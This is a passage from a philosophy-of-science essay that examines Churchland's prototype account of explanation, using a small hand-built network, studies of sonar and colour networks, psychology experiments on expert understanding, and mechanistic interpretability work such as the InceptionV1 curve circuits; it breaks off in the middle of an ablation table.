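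In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, the mechanist Carl Craver groups Churchland with Hempel because both think that people explain a thing by bringing it under a general representation. That representation is a law for Hempel and a pattern of activity in a brain for Churchland.

### Why a shadow does not explain a flagpole

Explanations are a mixed lot. Some cite causes, some cite purposes and some cite rules of conduct. Churchland wanted one account for all of them, and his proposal was that the process is always the same and only the prototypes differ. Churchland distinguishes these kinds:

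- Property-cluster prototypes represent features that usually occur together. Someone who recognises a lump as ice understands why it is cold and slippery.
- Etiological prototypes, from the Greek word for cause, represent a typical sequence of events, such as a container tilting and the liquid running out.
- Practical prototypes represent means and ends, and people use them to understand why a knife has a thin blade.
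- Superordinate prototypes are types of types. They help people understand a regularity, for instance why all the planets move in ellipses, by placing it under a wider one.
- Social-interaction prototypes lie behind moral, legal and etiquette explanations, such as why it was wrong to leave without paying.
- Motivational prototypes represent the usual ways in which people's wants and beliefs lead them to act.

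Etiological prototypes are meant to deal with cases such as the flagpole and its shadow. In the prototype for shadows, light travels from the sun, the pole blocks some of it, and the ground behind the pole stays dark, in that order. Nobody has a prototype in which a longer shadow makes the pole taller. A surveyor who calculates the pole's height from its shadow also uses a prototype, but that prototype is for measuring and gives no understanding of why the pole is that tall.

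The same idea applies to the small network's weight of −2, which people can also work out backwards from an output. If gradient descent had found that weight, understanding why it is −2 would require an etiological prototype for training, in which a change of weight follows an error.

The barometer is a harder case for Churchland. Its reading falls before the storm arrives but doesn't cause it. A brain that had met this sequence often enough would presumably still form a prototype with the reading first and the storm second. Churchland left for another occasion the question of how brains tell real causal processes from mere sequences. So he can explain how a person who has grasped the right causal order represents it, but not how the person worked it out.

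### Good and bad understanding

People can activate the wrong prototype; for example, the thing in the bush might be string. Churchland therefore needed a standard for good understanding, and McCauley quotes his four criteria. The activated prototype should be a rich portrait of the general type. The input should warrant it, meaning that the input should not fit several prototypes about equally well. The prototype should be correct relative to the others the person has available. Finally, it should belong to the most unified arrangement of the person's knowledge as a whole.

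For Churchland, whether an understanding is correct depends on which prototypes the person has. In the eighteenth century, many chemists followed Georg Stahl in thinking that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A chemist who had never heard of oxygen had no better prototype for a burning candle than something losing phlogiston. By Churchland's standard, this understanding could count as correct until someone came up with a better prototype. Hempel and Oppenheim required premises to be true in order to rule out such cases.

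Churchland more or less accepted the consequence. He judged knowledge by how well the person continues to perform, and doubted that a brain should aim for sentences that match the facts. By that measure, the phlogiston chemists did have a problem, because they failed to predict some results. People can also hold both prototypes and compare them. Antoine Lavoisier, who championed oxygen, knew the chemistry of phlogiston well enough to answer a book by its defender Richard Kirwan chapter by chapter, and Kirwan changed sides soon afterwards.

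Churchland used neural networks to argue for preferring simple, unified explanations, a preference philosophers had often treated as a matter of taste. Churchland pointed out that a network with too many hidden units can handle its training examples with a series of ad hoc solutions, and then does badly on new cases. A network with fewer units has to find something the examples have in common. The argument impressed McCauley because nobody had expected neural networks to provide evidence about simplicity.

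The sonar results support the argument only weakly. When Gorman and Sejnowski went from 12 hidden units to 24, accuracy rose from 99.8 to 100 per cent on the balanced training set and fell from 90.4 to 89.2 on the test set. The argument predicts that fall, but it is smaller than the typical variation between runs, and with the random divisions the difference was only 0.2 points. The 12-unit network also had 744 weights for 104 training examples, so its size hardly forced an economical solution. Researchers have since found that networks with far more weights than examples can do very well on new cases. Unity may still be a virtue in what a network or a person has learned, but the number of hidden units is a poor measure of it.

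### Huygens and the reuse of old prototypes

Scientists sometimes come to understand something in a new way within an afternoon, which is hard to explain if prototypes come from slow training on many examples. Churchland thought that most scientific revolutions happen when someone applies a prototype from one subject to another. He also considered the possibility that connections between neurons sometimes change quickly, and that small changes in the weights can greatly change the regions of an activation space.

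Churchland illustrates this with Christiaan Huygens, who proposed in the seventeenth century that light consists of waves. Huygens already knew about waves from sound. Sound bounces off walls, as light bounces off mirrors, and two sounds can cross without disturbing each other, as two beams of light can. According to Churchland, information about light, together with a new context that Huygens largely supplied himself, produced a pattern of activity in his brain close to his existing prototype for sound. Huygens could then use everything in that prototype without having to learn it again from light.

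Reusing a prototype is fast because it gives a person many expectations at once, but the person can't tell from the prototype alone which of them carry over. Sound needs a medium such as air, so Huygens supposed that light must have one too, an invisible ether that fills space. Physicists spent much of the nineteenth century trying to describe this ether and eventually gave it up.

McCauley thinks Churchland's account leaves out the most interesting part. It describes what Huygens achieved, but doesn't explain how he came to supply the new context, or how a network could distinguish the parts of its input to be understood from the parts that provide context.

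### What the later books change

In Churchland's 1989 account, a prototype was basically a point or a small region in activation space. A point represents activity at one moment, so it suits an object such as a mouse better than a causal process such as a spill, which takes time. Churchland's later work gives a larger role to recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back in as input and so pass through a series of states. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), the prototype of a causal process is a path through activation space.

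The later books also describe activation spaces as maps. A dot on a street map stands for a particular church because of where it lies in relation to the other dots and lines. Churchland held that a point in an activation space likewise stands for a particular kind of thing because of its distances from the other points. On this view, a scientific theory is a whole activation space that learning has shaped, and two people have the same theory if their maps have the same shape, even if their individual neurons respond to different things. Churchland developed this view partly in answer to two persistent critics, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore.

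He even gave a formula for comparing maps. It takes each pair of prototypes on one map, finds the distance L1 between them, finds the corresponding distance L2 on the other map, and computes

similarity = 1 − the average of |L1 − L2| ÷ (L1 + L2).

Suppose one person's prototypes for three faces lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart and another person's lie 3, 4 and 6 units apart. Dividing the difference between each pair of matching distances by their sum gives 0, 0 and 1/11. The average of these fractions is about 0.03, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.97.

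Fujiwara argues that the map view fits badly with the account of explanation. In Fujiwara's example, two visitors to an aquarium wonder why an animal is swimming on its back. Both have the same map of water creatures and recognise the animal as a horseshoe crab. Horseshoe crabs do swim on their backs, but only one visitor can get this fact from the concept, because that visitor's neurons respond to ways of swimming and the other's respond to something else. By Churchland's formula the two have the same theory, yet only one can explain what the animal is doing.

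Further conditions for having the same theory might rescue the view, but Fujiwara finds difficulties with each proposed condition. The objection does not affect Churchland's account of perception, and it may not affect his account of causal processes as paths. But it shows that two people can both recognise a type and still differ greatly in what they can explain. The 1989 version, which requires a rich prototype, seems to handle this case better than the maps do.

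### The network's prototypes and the researcher's

The sonar network has a cylinder prototype and a rock prototype in its hidden layer, and a researcher who studies the network has separate prototypes in their own brain. Only the researcher's prototypes bear on whether the researcher understands the network.

The three people who judged the echoes did about as well as the network, and through training they had presumably acquired their own prototypes for cylinders and rocks. In Churchland's sense they understood something about echoes, but they could have done so without knowing that the network existed.

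Recent enthusiasm for Churchland is mostly about the prototypes inside networks. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, recommends his framework for thinking about large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The post argues that the technical advances since the 1980s are mostly philosophically insignificant, since today's systems still consist of layers of units with weights between them. It concludes that if Churchland is right, such a model's activation space is its map of the world, and the model may well know and understand things. Even if this is correct, people could still have no idea how the model does it, just as a patient may not know how a doctor recognises measles.

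Churchland wrote that knowing how a network's activation space divides into regions may be enough to predict its behaviour in the short term, and is a better guide than the weights to whether two networks or two people will behave alike. Predicting how the regions will shift with further learning requires knowing the weights. If a trained network's weights no longer change, knowing the regions would seem to be enough to predict its behaviour. But this only tells us which facts to collect, and a person can collect facts about the regions without understanding them any better than they understood the weights.

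Churchland's account implies that researchers understand a trained network when the network, or some description of it, activates a suitable prototype in their brains. He did not make this claim himself in the 1989 chapter, where he wrote about people who understand mice, planets and light, and used artificial networks as a model of their brains. But his account is meant to cover all explanatory understanding, so it should cover this case too.

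A suitable prototype for the sonar network might be "a device that compares each case with two typical patterns". Someone who thinks of it this way will expect uncertain answers for an echo halfway between the patterns, and minor damage to make the network slightly worse without stopping it from working. These expectations are useful, and nobody could get them at a glance from a list of 744 weights.

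However, high accuracy alone would not warrant that prototype. A much simpler method, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar echo on file, got 82.7 per cent right on the same data, not far below the network's 84.7 per cent with random divisions. "A device that looks up the nearest stored example" would fit the network's score about as well. To choose between the two prototypes, a person would have to look at the hidden layer, or at which echoes each method gets wrong.

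### Two types that fit the small network

The network with nine numbers raises the same difficulty in a form anyone can check. A logician who reads its four-row table will immediately think of exclusive or, meaning "exactly one input is on".

Someone who is used to drawing graphs might also notice that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, s. From s = 0 to s = 1, only h1 is active, so the output is s and rises from 0 to 1. Above 1, h2 is active as well, and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which falls back to 0 at s = 2. The graph looks like a tent with its peak at s = 1.

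"Exactly one input is on" and "a tent-shaped function of the sum" both fit all four rows, but they predict different outputs when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0. One input is on, more strongly than usual, and the other is off, so the logician should expect a 1. The sum is 2, where the tent-shaped function is back to 0, so the other person should expect a 0. The network computes h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 2 − 2·1 = 0.

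The network's activation space fits the tent. Inputs (2, 0) put the hidden units at (2, 1), the same point as when both inputs are on, so the output must be the same in both cases. A researcher can therefore find out which type to use by looking at the hidden layer. The two sets of prototypes are related here, since facts about how a network groups its inputs can help activate the right type in a person's head.

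The logician's understanding does well on some of Churchland's four marks and less well on others. The table alone is ambiguous, so neither type has much warrant until the person has seen the formulas or tried other inputs. Exclusive or is a rich type for a logician, who knows how it combines with other operations and that no single unit can compute it. It also fits with the rest of what a logician knows. For anyone who has never thought of the tent, it is correct relative to the available alternatives. But it gives the wrong answer at (2, 0), and a person who knew fewer types would be less likely to suspect this beforehand.

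The comparison to a tent also has limits. A real tent stops at the ground, but the function's line keeps going down below zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, for example, the sum is 3 and the output is 3 − 2·2 = −1. The word "tent" also doesn't indicate which of the nine numbers brings the line down. If the weight of −2 were −1, the output would stay at 1 for every sum above 1, and someone who knew only that the function was tent-shaped could not have predicted that.

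## Is recognising a type enough for explanation?

People recognise faces without explaining anything, which counts against Churchland's view that spotting a mouse and explaining an event are the same kind of achievement. The same is true of a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell helped to build around 1990, which Churchland liked to use to illustrate his ideas. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) reports that the network identified 98 per cent of new photographs of the eleven people in its training set and judged the sex of strangers correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Neither result explains why any of these people looked the way they did.

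In such cases, though, nobody was puzzled. Suppose instead that a woman sees a man waving at her across the street and wonders why. She then recognises him as a former neighbour, which explains the wave but not his face. Medin and Rips give a similar example in *Concepts and Categories*, their review of psychological research. Someone who recognises a cylindrical object as a flashlight can infer that it contains batteries, has a switch and will normally produce a beam of light when the switch is pressed.

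A defender of Churchland can say that recognition explains something when the prototype brings knowledge that bears on a puzzling fact. Churchland himself required that the prototype be rich, which isn't quite the same. For example, a portrait painter may have a very rich prototype for faces and still not know why a sitter's face has turned red.

### Labels that only rename

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, and the examiners applaud. The student has correctly identified opium as a type of thing, one with the power to cause sleep, but this adds little to the fact the examiners asked him to explain.

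The answer has a little value because it implies that the opium itself causes the sleep, and not the alcohol in which patients often drank it. A patient who takes opium in water should therefore fall asleep too. A pharmacologist can infer far more from the type "drug that acts on opioid receptors". They will also expect opium to relieve pain, slow the breathing, cause constipation and lose some of its effect with regular use, and they will expect naloxone, which blocks those receptors, to wake the patient.

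Churchland can exclude the medical student's answer because a prototype that contains almost nothing except "causes sleep" is extremely poor. But the portrait painter's problem comes up again. A historian may know a great deal about opium, including how farmers harvest it and the wars fought over it, but none of this helps explain why it makes people sleepy.

The label "exclusive or" can be empty in the same way. Suppose someone who has seen the four-row table for the small network asks why the output is 0 when both inputs are on. Answering "because the network computes exclusive or" only names the table. But if the same person asks why the network has a hidden layer, the label is informative, because no single unit can compute exclusive or and the table doesn't show this. So whether a label explains anything depends on the question and on what the person asking already knows.

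### A wrong type, or none

A person who has activated the wrong prototype may feel just as enlightened as one who has activated the right one. In the invented sonar example, the new echo lay much closer to the cylinder prototype than to the rock prototype, but an oddly shaped rock could have produced the same activations. The input would still meet Churchland's criterion of warrant, and the prototype would be just as rich. Only his criterion of correctness could fail, and neither the network nor a person in the same position could detect the error from the activation pattern.

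Churchland's best reply is that such mistakes show up in use, for instance when a diver finds a rock. This is reasonable if someone eventually checks, but an explanation can satisfy people by how it sounds before anyone does. Khalifa and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience, or other irrelevant detail about smaller parts, misled laypeople judging explanations.

Some phenomena may also fit none of the types a person has. In 1989, Churchland answered that people can apply an old prototype to a new subject, as Huygens did when he treated light as waves. He returned to the question in *To Transform the Phenomena*, first published in 1997, using recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, unlike one without feedback, earlier activity affects how the network processes the next input, so the same data can produce a different pattern without any change in the weights.

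Churchland took this to support the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who advised scientists to develop many competing theories because a new theory can lead them to data they would never have looked for under the old one. Feyerabend's best-known example was Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in water. People had watched it for decades before the theory that heat is molecular motion let them recognise it as evidence against the thermodynamics of the time.

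This explains how someone who already has two theories can see a phenomenon in two ways. It explains less about where a new type comes from when no existing one is similar. A person who has never thought of a tent-shaped function can still work through the small network's formulas, notice that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and draw the graph. They will then have a type for the next network of this kind. Churchland allowed that people can arrive at a prototype by working through an argument, but here the person did not have the prototype until the argument produced it. Their understanding seems to have come from working through the formulas, and they then retain it as a prototype.

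### What makes an explanation correct

Hempel judged an explanation by its logical form and the truth of its premises. Salmon judged it by whether it traces the real processes behind the event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts both with approaches that start from how people actually explain things, including some based on cognitive science. Churchland's account belongs with these. A critic can object that the same thing could happen in a person's head whether or not the explanation is correct.

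According to McCauley, Churchland thought people would go on judging reasoning as good or bad, perhaps with better concepts than today's, and did not want to replace those judgements with mere descriptions of brains. He also insisted that judging knowledge by performance would raise the standard, because it meant looking for goals more valuable than truth.

Performance may be a good standard for a whole brain, but it is an awkward one for a single explanation. A sailor who steers by the belief that the stars turn around the earth may steer well, yet has the wrong explanation of why the stars rise and set. Churchland could reply that the belief fails elsewhere, for example when astronomers try to reconcile it with the motions of the planets. But he would then be relying on the earth's rotation, which is a fact about the world and not about anyone's prototypes.

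Two chapters of *The Churchlands and Their Critics* (McCauley, ed., 1996) discuss this side of Churchland's work. William Lycan's "Paul Churchland's PDP Approach to Explanation" is about the account of explanation. In "What should a connectionist philosophy of science look like?", Bechtel read Churchland as proposing that connectionism, the study of thinking by means of neural networks, offers radical and useful new ways of understanding both theories and explanations. Churchland replied to both in the same volume.

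Bechtel's later work keeps Churchland's idea that explanations need not consist of sentences, but focuses on what scientists put on paper and screens. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, note that biologists often use diagrams to describe a mechanism and simulations to reason about it. Toon (2015), in *Where is the understanding?*, goes further and argues that understanding itself is often spread across brain, body and world, because tools and written materials play such a large part in people's thinking.

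Toon's view has some appeal, because the small network is hard to follow without pencil and paper. But if a sheet of paper can be part of someone's understanding, it seems that a computer running the network could be too, and then everyone with a copy of a network would already understand it. A diagram is different, at least in degree, because the person still has to work out from it what would happen.

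Churchland's account can describe how a person holds an explanation in mind, but whether the explanation is right depends on the facts of the case.

### Can differently wired brains share a prototype?

If understanding is the activation of a prototype, a student who understands a teacher's explanation must acquire a prototype like the teacher's. But no two brains have the same connections, and they may not even have the same number of neurons. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that Churchland could not explain what it would mean for two such brains to have the same prototype.

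Churchland said that two concepts are similar if they lie close together in an activation space. Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. They thought the dimensions of the two spaces would at least have to mean the same thing, but the question of when two dimensions mean the same thing was, in their view, "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

The alternative was that a point gets its meaning from its relations to all the other points. Fodor and Lepore thought this was worse, because what a person meant by "dog" would then depend on what they meant by "lightbulb" and everything else. Two people who differed about anything would mean different things by every word. They argued that this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

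Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that meaning depends on relations between points but deny that this makes two spaces impossible to compare. Their method, which they also used in a longer paper in 2000, doesn't require anyone to know what the dimensions mean, or even that the two spaces have equally many. It has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same set of inputs and record the pattern of hidden activity that each input produces.
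2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if the distances in one network rise in exact proportion to those in the other, and about 0 if there is no such relation.

Suppose three faces lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart in one network and 6, 8 and 10 units apart in another. Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the correlation between the two sets of distances, is 1 because the second arrangement is only an enlargement of the first. The measure also ignores shifts, rotations and reflections. Churchland's formula for comparing maps gives a similarity of just 0.67, because each pair of corresponding distances differs by a third of its sum.

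Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample showed how much light it reflected at various wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. One encoding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1, another used the same values written as 96 binary digits, and a third spread each value over five units. The fourth left out the light data and used only the three digits of the sample's position in the list. A network could learn from these digits because the samples were listed by colour.

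Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding always had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings of the light had correlations above 0.8, and correlations with the networks that saw only list positions were somewhat lower. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, networks with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93.

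This is good evidence that networks with different weights, and even different numbers of units, can arrange the same inputs in much the same way. In the second experiment, the correlation between hidden patterns and inputs was only 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks did not simply copy the arrangement from their inputs. The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The three encodings of the light were already fairly similar, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1. When Laakso and Cottrell compared the light encoding with the list positions in the second experiment, the correlation between the hidden layers was only about 0.3. They put this down mostly to shorter training, which may be right, but this comparison was also the hardest test and gave the worst result.

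The method also relies on knowing which input produced each point. If red, yellow and blue lay equally far from one another in both networks, nobody could match the points across networks from the distances alone. Researchers can show both networks the same colour sample, but it is less clear what they should show two chemists to compare their prototypes for phlogiston. So Laakso and Cottrell answered the claim that nobody could compare two activation spaces, but Fodor and Lepore could still ask about concepts that don't correspond to any particular stimulus.

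Later results are more mixed. Townsend trained a wide range of new networks and found that those for colour developed consistent arrangements, which also matched people's judgements of which colours are alike. In the networks for faces, however, the relations between categories could vary between networks and didn't always match people's sense of which faces are similar. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that a high score on comparisons based on distances can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms of the systems they compare. There are now many rival measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that researchers are still trying to work out what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

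There is also some evidence from brain studies. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers predicted which colour a person was looking at using a model trained on other people's brain activity. Bannert, one of the researchers, cautioned in Neuroscience News' *Your Red Is My Red* that this doesn't show that red looks the same to everyone. Churchland's account doesn't require it to, because a teacher and a student can share an explanation if their prototypes support the same inferences. But the colour experiments don't test prototypes like "wave" or "exclusive or", which are closer than "red" to the ones that matter for explanation.

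### Physics problems, robots and zips

Psychologists have studied how people use types to solve problems and explain things. In the best-known study, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser gave 24 problems from a mechanics textbook to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Each person sorted the problems into groups by how they would solve them, without solving them.

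Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle required, such as the conservation of energy, even if one problem involved a spring and the other a slope. Chi and colleagues also asked a few people to say everything they could about terms such as "inclined plane". A novice might mention the angle, the block and the friction, while an expert soon got to the principles that could solve the problem and the conditions for using them.

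This supports Churchland's emphasis on rich prototypes. Everyone in the study could recognise an inclined plane, but the experts' type included a method for working out what the block would do. Two details fit his account less well. The experts took about 45 seconds to sort each problem, compared with 30 for the others, so they did not simply recognise the types at a glance. Their types also contained general laws, which suggests that prototypes and Hempel's laws can work together.

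Sixteen people is also a small sample. In 2011 Andrew Mason and Chandralekha Singh reported a similar study, using some of the original problems, with three introductory physics classes of more than a hundred students each. They found a large overlap between the better beginners and graduate students. The difference between sorting by objects and sorting by principles seems real, but it doesn't separate beginners from experts as cleanly as the 1981 study suggested.

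Khalifa and colleagues note that how well people reason depends on what a problem is about as well as on its logical form. One interpretation is that people sometimes don't apply formal rules at all. They also describe a brain-imaging experiment that used arguments of the same form, some about real things and some without meaningful content. People did about equally well on both, but the arguments about real things engaged a network that included language areas, while the others engaged areas for spatial processing. Psychologists dispute how to interpret this result. It makes it harder to argue that all understanding is one kind of deduction, but it gives little support to the view that all understanding is one kind of recognition.

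Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo studied how explaining affects learning in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010). They showed people drawings of eight robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Body shape, square or round, matched the type for six of the eight. Foot shape, pointed or flat, matched it for all eight, but this was harder to notice because the feet all looked different. Some participants explained why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, while others described the robots.

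The people who explained were more likely to discover the pattern in the feet and use it to classify new robots, while those who described the robots remembered more individual details. In further experiments, Williams and Lombrozo found that explaining had the same advantage over thinking aloud and over studying the robots however people liked. Trying to explain seems to make people look for a type that covers every case, which fits Churchland's view that understanding should belong to a unified arrangement of knowledge. The finding fits Kitcher's theory about as well, since the pattern in the feet is also the more unifying rule.

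The same habit can do harm. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Lombrozo and collaborators found in later experiments that people who try to explain data with no real pattern can misclassify cases and make inaccurate predictions. Someone looking for a trained network's type may likewise see one that isn't there.

The strongest evidence against trusting a sense of recognition comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, including zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the devices work and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

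The ratings fell when people tried to write the explanations and again after the harder question. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it again in a study of 33 undergraduates and in another with students from a less selective university. The drop was much smaller or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, the plots of films or how to do things such as baking biscuits, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. People overrated their understanding most for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts, apparently because seeing parts such as the teeth of a zip makes people think they know how the device works.

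More recent work on government policies supports the same conclusion. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications, with 1,054 participants in total, of an earlier study on explaining complex policies. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain how a policy would work. The replications did not support the earlier study's further claim that this makes people's political views more moderate.

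All these people could recognise a zip or a helicopter. Their prototypes may have been rich in Churchland's sense, with plenty of information about what the thing looks like and what it is for. But they thought this information included the mechanism, and they discovered their mistake only when they had to explain how the thing worked. Because people rated their own understanding, the studies measure the illusion better than they measure how much anyone knew. They still give a good reason not to accept "I see, it's one of those" as a test of understanding.

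### When a type does explain

The examples of the wave, the opium and the helicopter suggest that identifying a case's type explains a fact about the case if knowing the type lets a person correctly answer what-if questions about that fact, and the answers were not already in the description of the case.

When the second part is applied to a trained network, a description has to count as "containing" only what a person can get from it without doing the network's arithmetic. The nine numbers of the small network logically imply every answer about its outputs, so if "contain" meant "logically imply", no type could ever add anything. But a person can't see all those answers in the numbers. The tent therefore adds something even for someone who has read every weight, because it lets them see at a glance what they would otherwise have to calculate.

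The condition also handles cases that gave the earlier accounts trouble. A type in which storms follow falling barometers would suggest that someone could bring on a storm by pumping air out of the box around a barometer. That wouldn't work, so the type doesn't explain the storm. Birth control pills also don't explain why John Jones didn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

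Churchland could well say that someone with a knack for guessing a network's outputs has a prototype, though Beisbart doesn't count the knack as explanatory. If the knack works only on inputs like those the person has seen, and fails when someone changes a weight or removes a unit, that supports Beisbart. If it still worked after such changes, it would be much harder to say what the person lacked.

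We need experiments to find out whether a familiar type helps people predict a network, but in the small network anyone can check which predictions follow from each type. Suppose two people have seen only the four-row table, and one thinks "exclusive or" while the other thinks "a tent-shaped function of the sum".

| What if … | "Exclusive or" | "Tent" | The network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both inputs are on? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
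| the inputs are 2 and 0? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the inputs change from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5? | no answer | no change | 0.8 both times |
| a single unit has to do the job? | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| the weight of −2 becomes −1? | no answer | no answer | the output stays at 1 for every sum above 1 |

The first row doesn't favour either type, because the answer was in the table they had seen. Recognising "exclusive or" explains why the network needs a hidden layer, but it leads to wrong answers or none about the other inputs. Recognising the tent leads to the right answers for these inputs and also explains why one unit isn't enough. As the sum increases, the output of a single unit with equal weights can rise or fall, but not rise and then fall. Only someone who knows what the second hidden unit does can answer the last question.

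## What does a mechanistic explanation of a network consist of?

With on/off inputs, unit h1 of the small network counts how many inputs are on, h2 computes how far that count exceeds one, and the output is the count minus twice the excess. Someone who knows this can see at once that changing the weight of −2 to −1 would make the output the count minus the excess, which is 1 whenever at least one input is on. The descriptions "exclusive or" and "tent" cover only how the network's output depends on its inputs, without identifying any part that someone could change.

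The mechanists think that biologists explain most things by describing parts in this way.

### Parts and activities

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what the things do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Their organisation matters too, because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were too far apart.

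A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. In A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and there is a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. For example, "Both inputs come on, h2 comes on, and the output is 0" leaves out the last activity, in which the output unit multiplies h2 by −2 and adds the result to h1.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism in much the same way, as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In their account, Hempel's laws themselves need explaining. For example, when cells extract energy from food, they use oxygen and make ATP, a molecule that stores energy, in a ratio of at most 1 to 3. Even if this is a law, it only states what happens, and biologists still want to know why. The ratio holds because the main reaction that makes ATP occurs three times in the sequence of steps that ends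 in water. Similarly, "a tent-shaped function of the sum" is a correct general statement about what the small network does, and the hidden units explain why it holds.

Mechanists can answer what-if questions without universal laws, which are rare in molecular biology. In an example from Machamer and colleagues, changing a single base in a stretch of DNA might lead the cell to build a protein that binds more tightly. Biologists can work this out from what the parts do.

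A description of a mechanism can give people the satisfaction of understanding without being true, just as a wrong type can. In the 1950s James Watson adapted an idea of George Gamow's and proposed that the building blocks of a protein line up by falling into differently shaped holes in RNA. Biologists soon found that the RNA was too similar across species to have the right holes for each species' proteins. Machamer and colleagues say that the holes still made protein synthesis intelligible, because they showed how it might happen. But a mechanistic description has an advantage over a type because it helps people find the mistake. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that when a prediction from a proposed mechanism fails, the failure often points to a particular part.

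### Taking a system apart and putting it back together

Researchers can break a system down by function or by structure. In functional decomposition, they start with the overall task and work out which smaller operations would add up to it. Structural decomposition means identifying the system's parts. Not every way of dividing a system helps explain it. If someone cut a heart into small cubes, for example, none of the cubes would have a function.

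Localisation means matching operations to parts. A successful match supports both the list of parts and the list of operations. In 1949 the cell biologists Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the Golgi apparatus, a structure seen in stained cells, was only an effect of the stain. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to it for packing, and after that no serious investigator doubted that it existed.

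In the small network, h1 does the counting, h2 measures the excess, and the output unit subtracts the excess twice. Each operation matches one part because people designed the network by hand, and training does not guarantee such a match.

After these steps, researchers can try recomposition, which means building a working model from the parts they think they have found. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes this stage as optional. Recomposition played a large part in the example Kästner and Crook use to show that people can explain a trained network mechanistically.

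That example concerns InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues made artificial images that activated each unit in its first five layers as strongly as possible, and sorted the units into families by what the images showed. One family seemed to respond to curves. They traced these units' connections back towards the input and found that early units respond to simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve units combine those.

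The team also tested the curve units on drawn curves, to rule out the possibility that the units were responding only to a few particular curved objects. Changing the colour and fill of the curves made no difference. Finally, one of the team set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same steps, and this network responded to test images in much the same way as the original. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, and its discoverers can describe what it does in a few sentences.

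Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt circuit a severe test, one that the proposed mechanism would probably have failed if it were wrong. The circuit is good evidence that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses those steps comes more from tracing its connections, because different mechanisms can produce similar responses.

### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

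In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour of the whole. It does if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. For example, the worm *C. elegans* backs away when someone taps it on the head. A certain touch neuron fires when this happens, and if researchers remove the neuron, the worm doesn't back away properly.

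Critics found the second half of the test incoherent, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, explain. The worm's backing away consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the movement first and then wait to see whether the parts follow. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answered by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input (the tap) to an output (the retreat). A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, and three experiments together can show that it does:

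- Supply the input while blocking the part, and see whether the output changes.
- Stimulate the part directly, and see whether the output follows.
- Supply the input, and see whether the part becomes active on the way to the output.

They add that the activity in the different experiments must match. Researchers can kill the touch neuron by overstimulating it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair could not kill it. The first result is therefore not evidence of how the worm responds to touch.

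All of this is easy to do on the small network. The table shows its output when intact and with a unit ablated (held at 0). The last column uses the version with a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 5), whose output weight is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Intact | Without h2 | Without h1 | Without h3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
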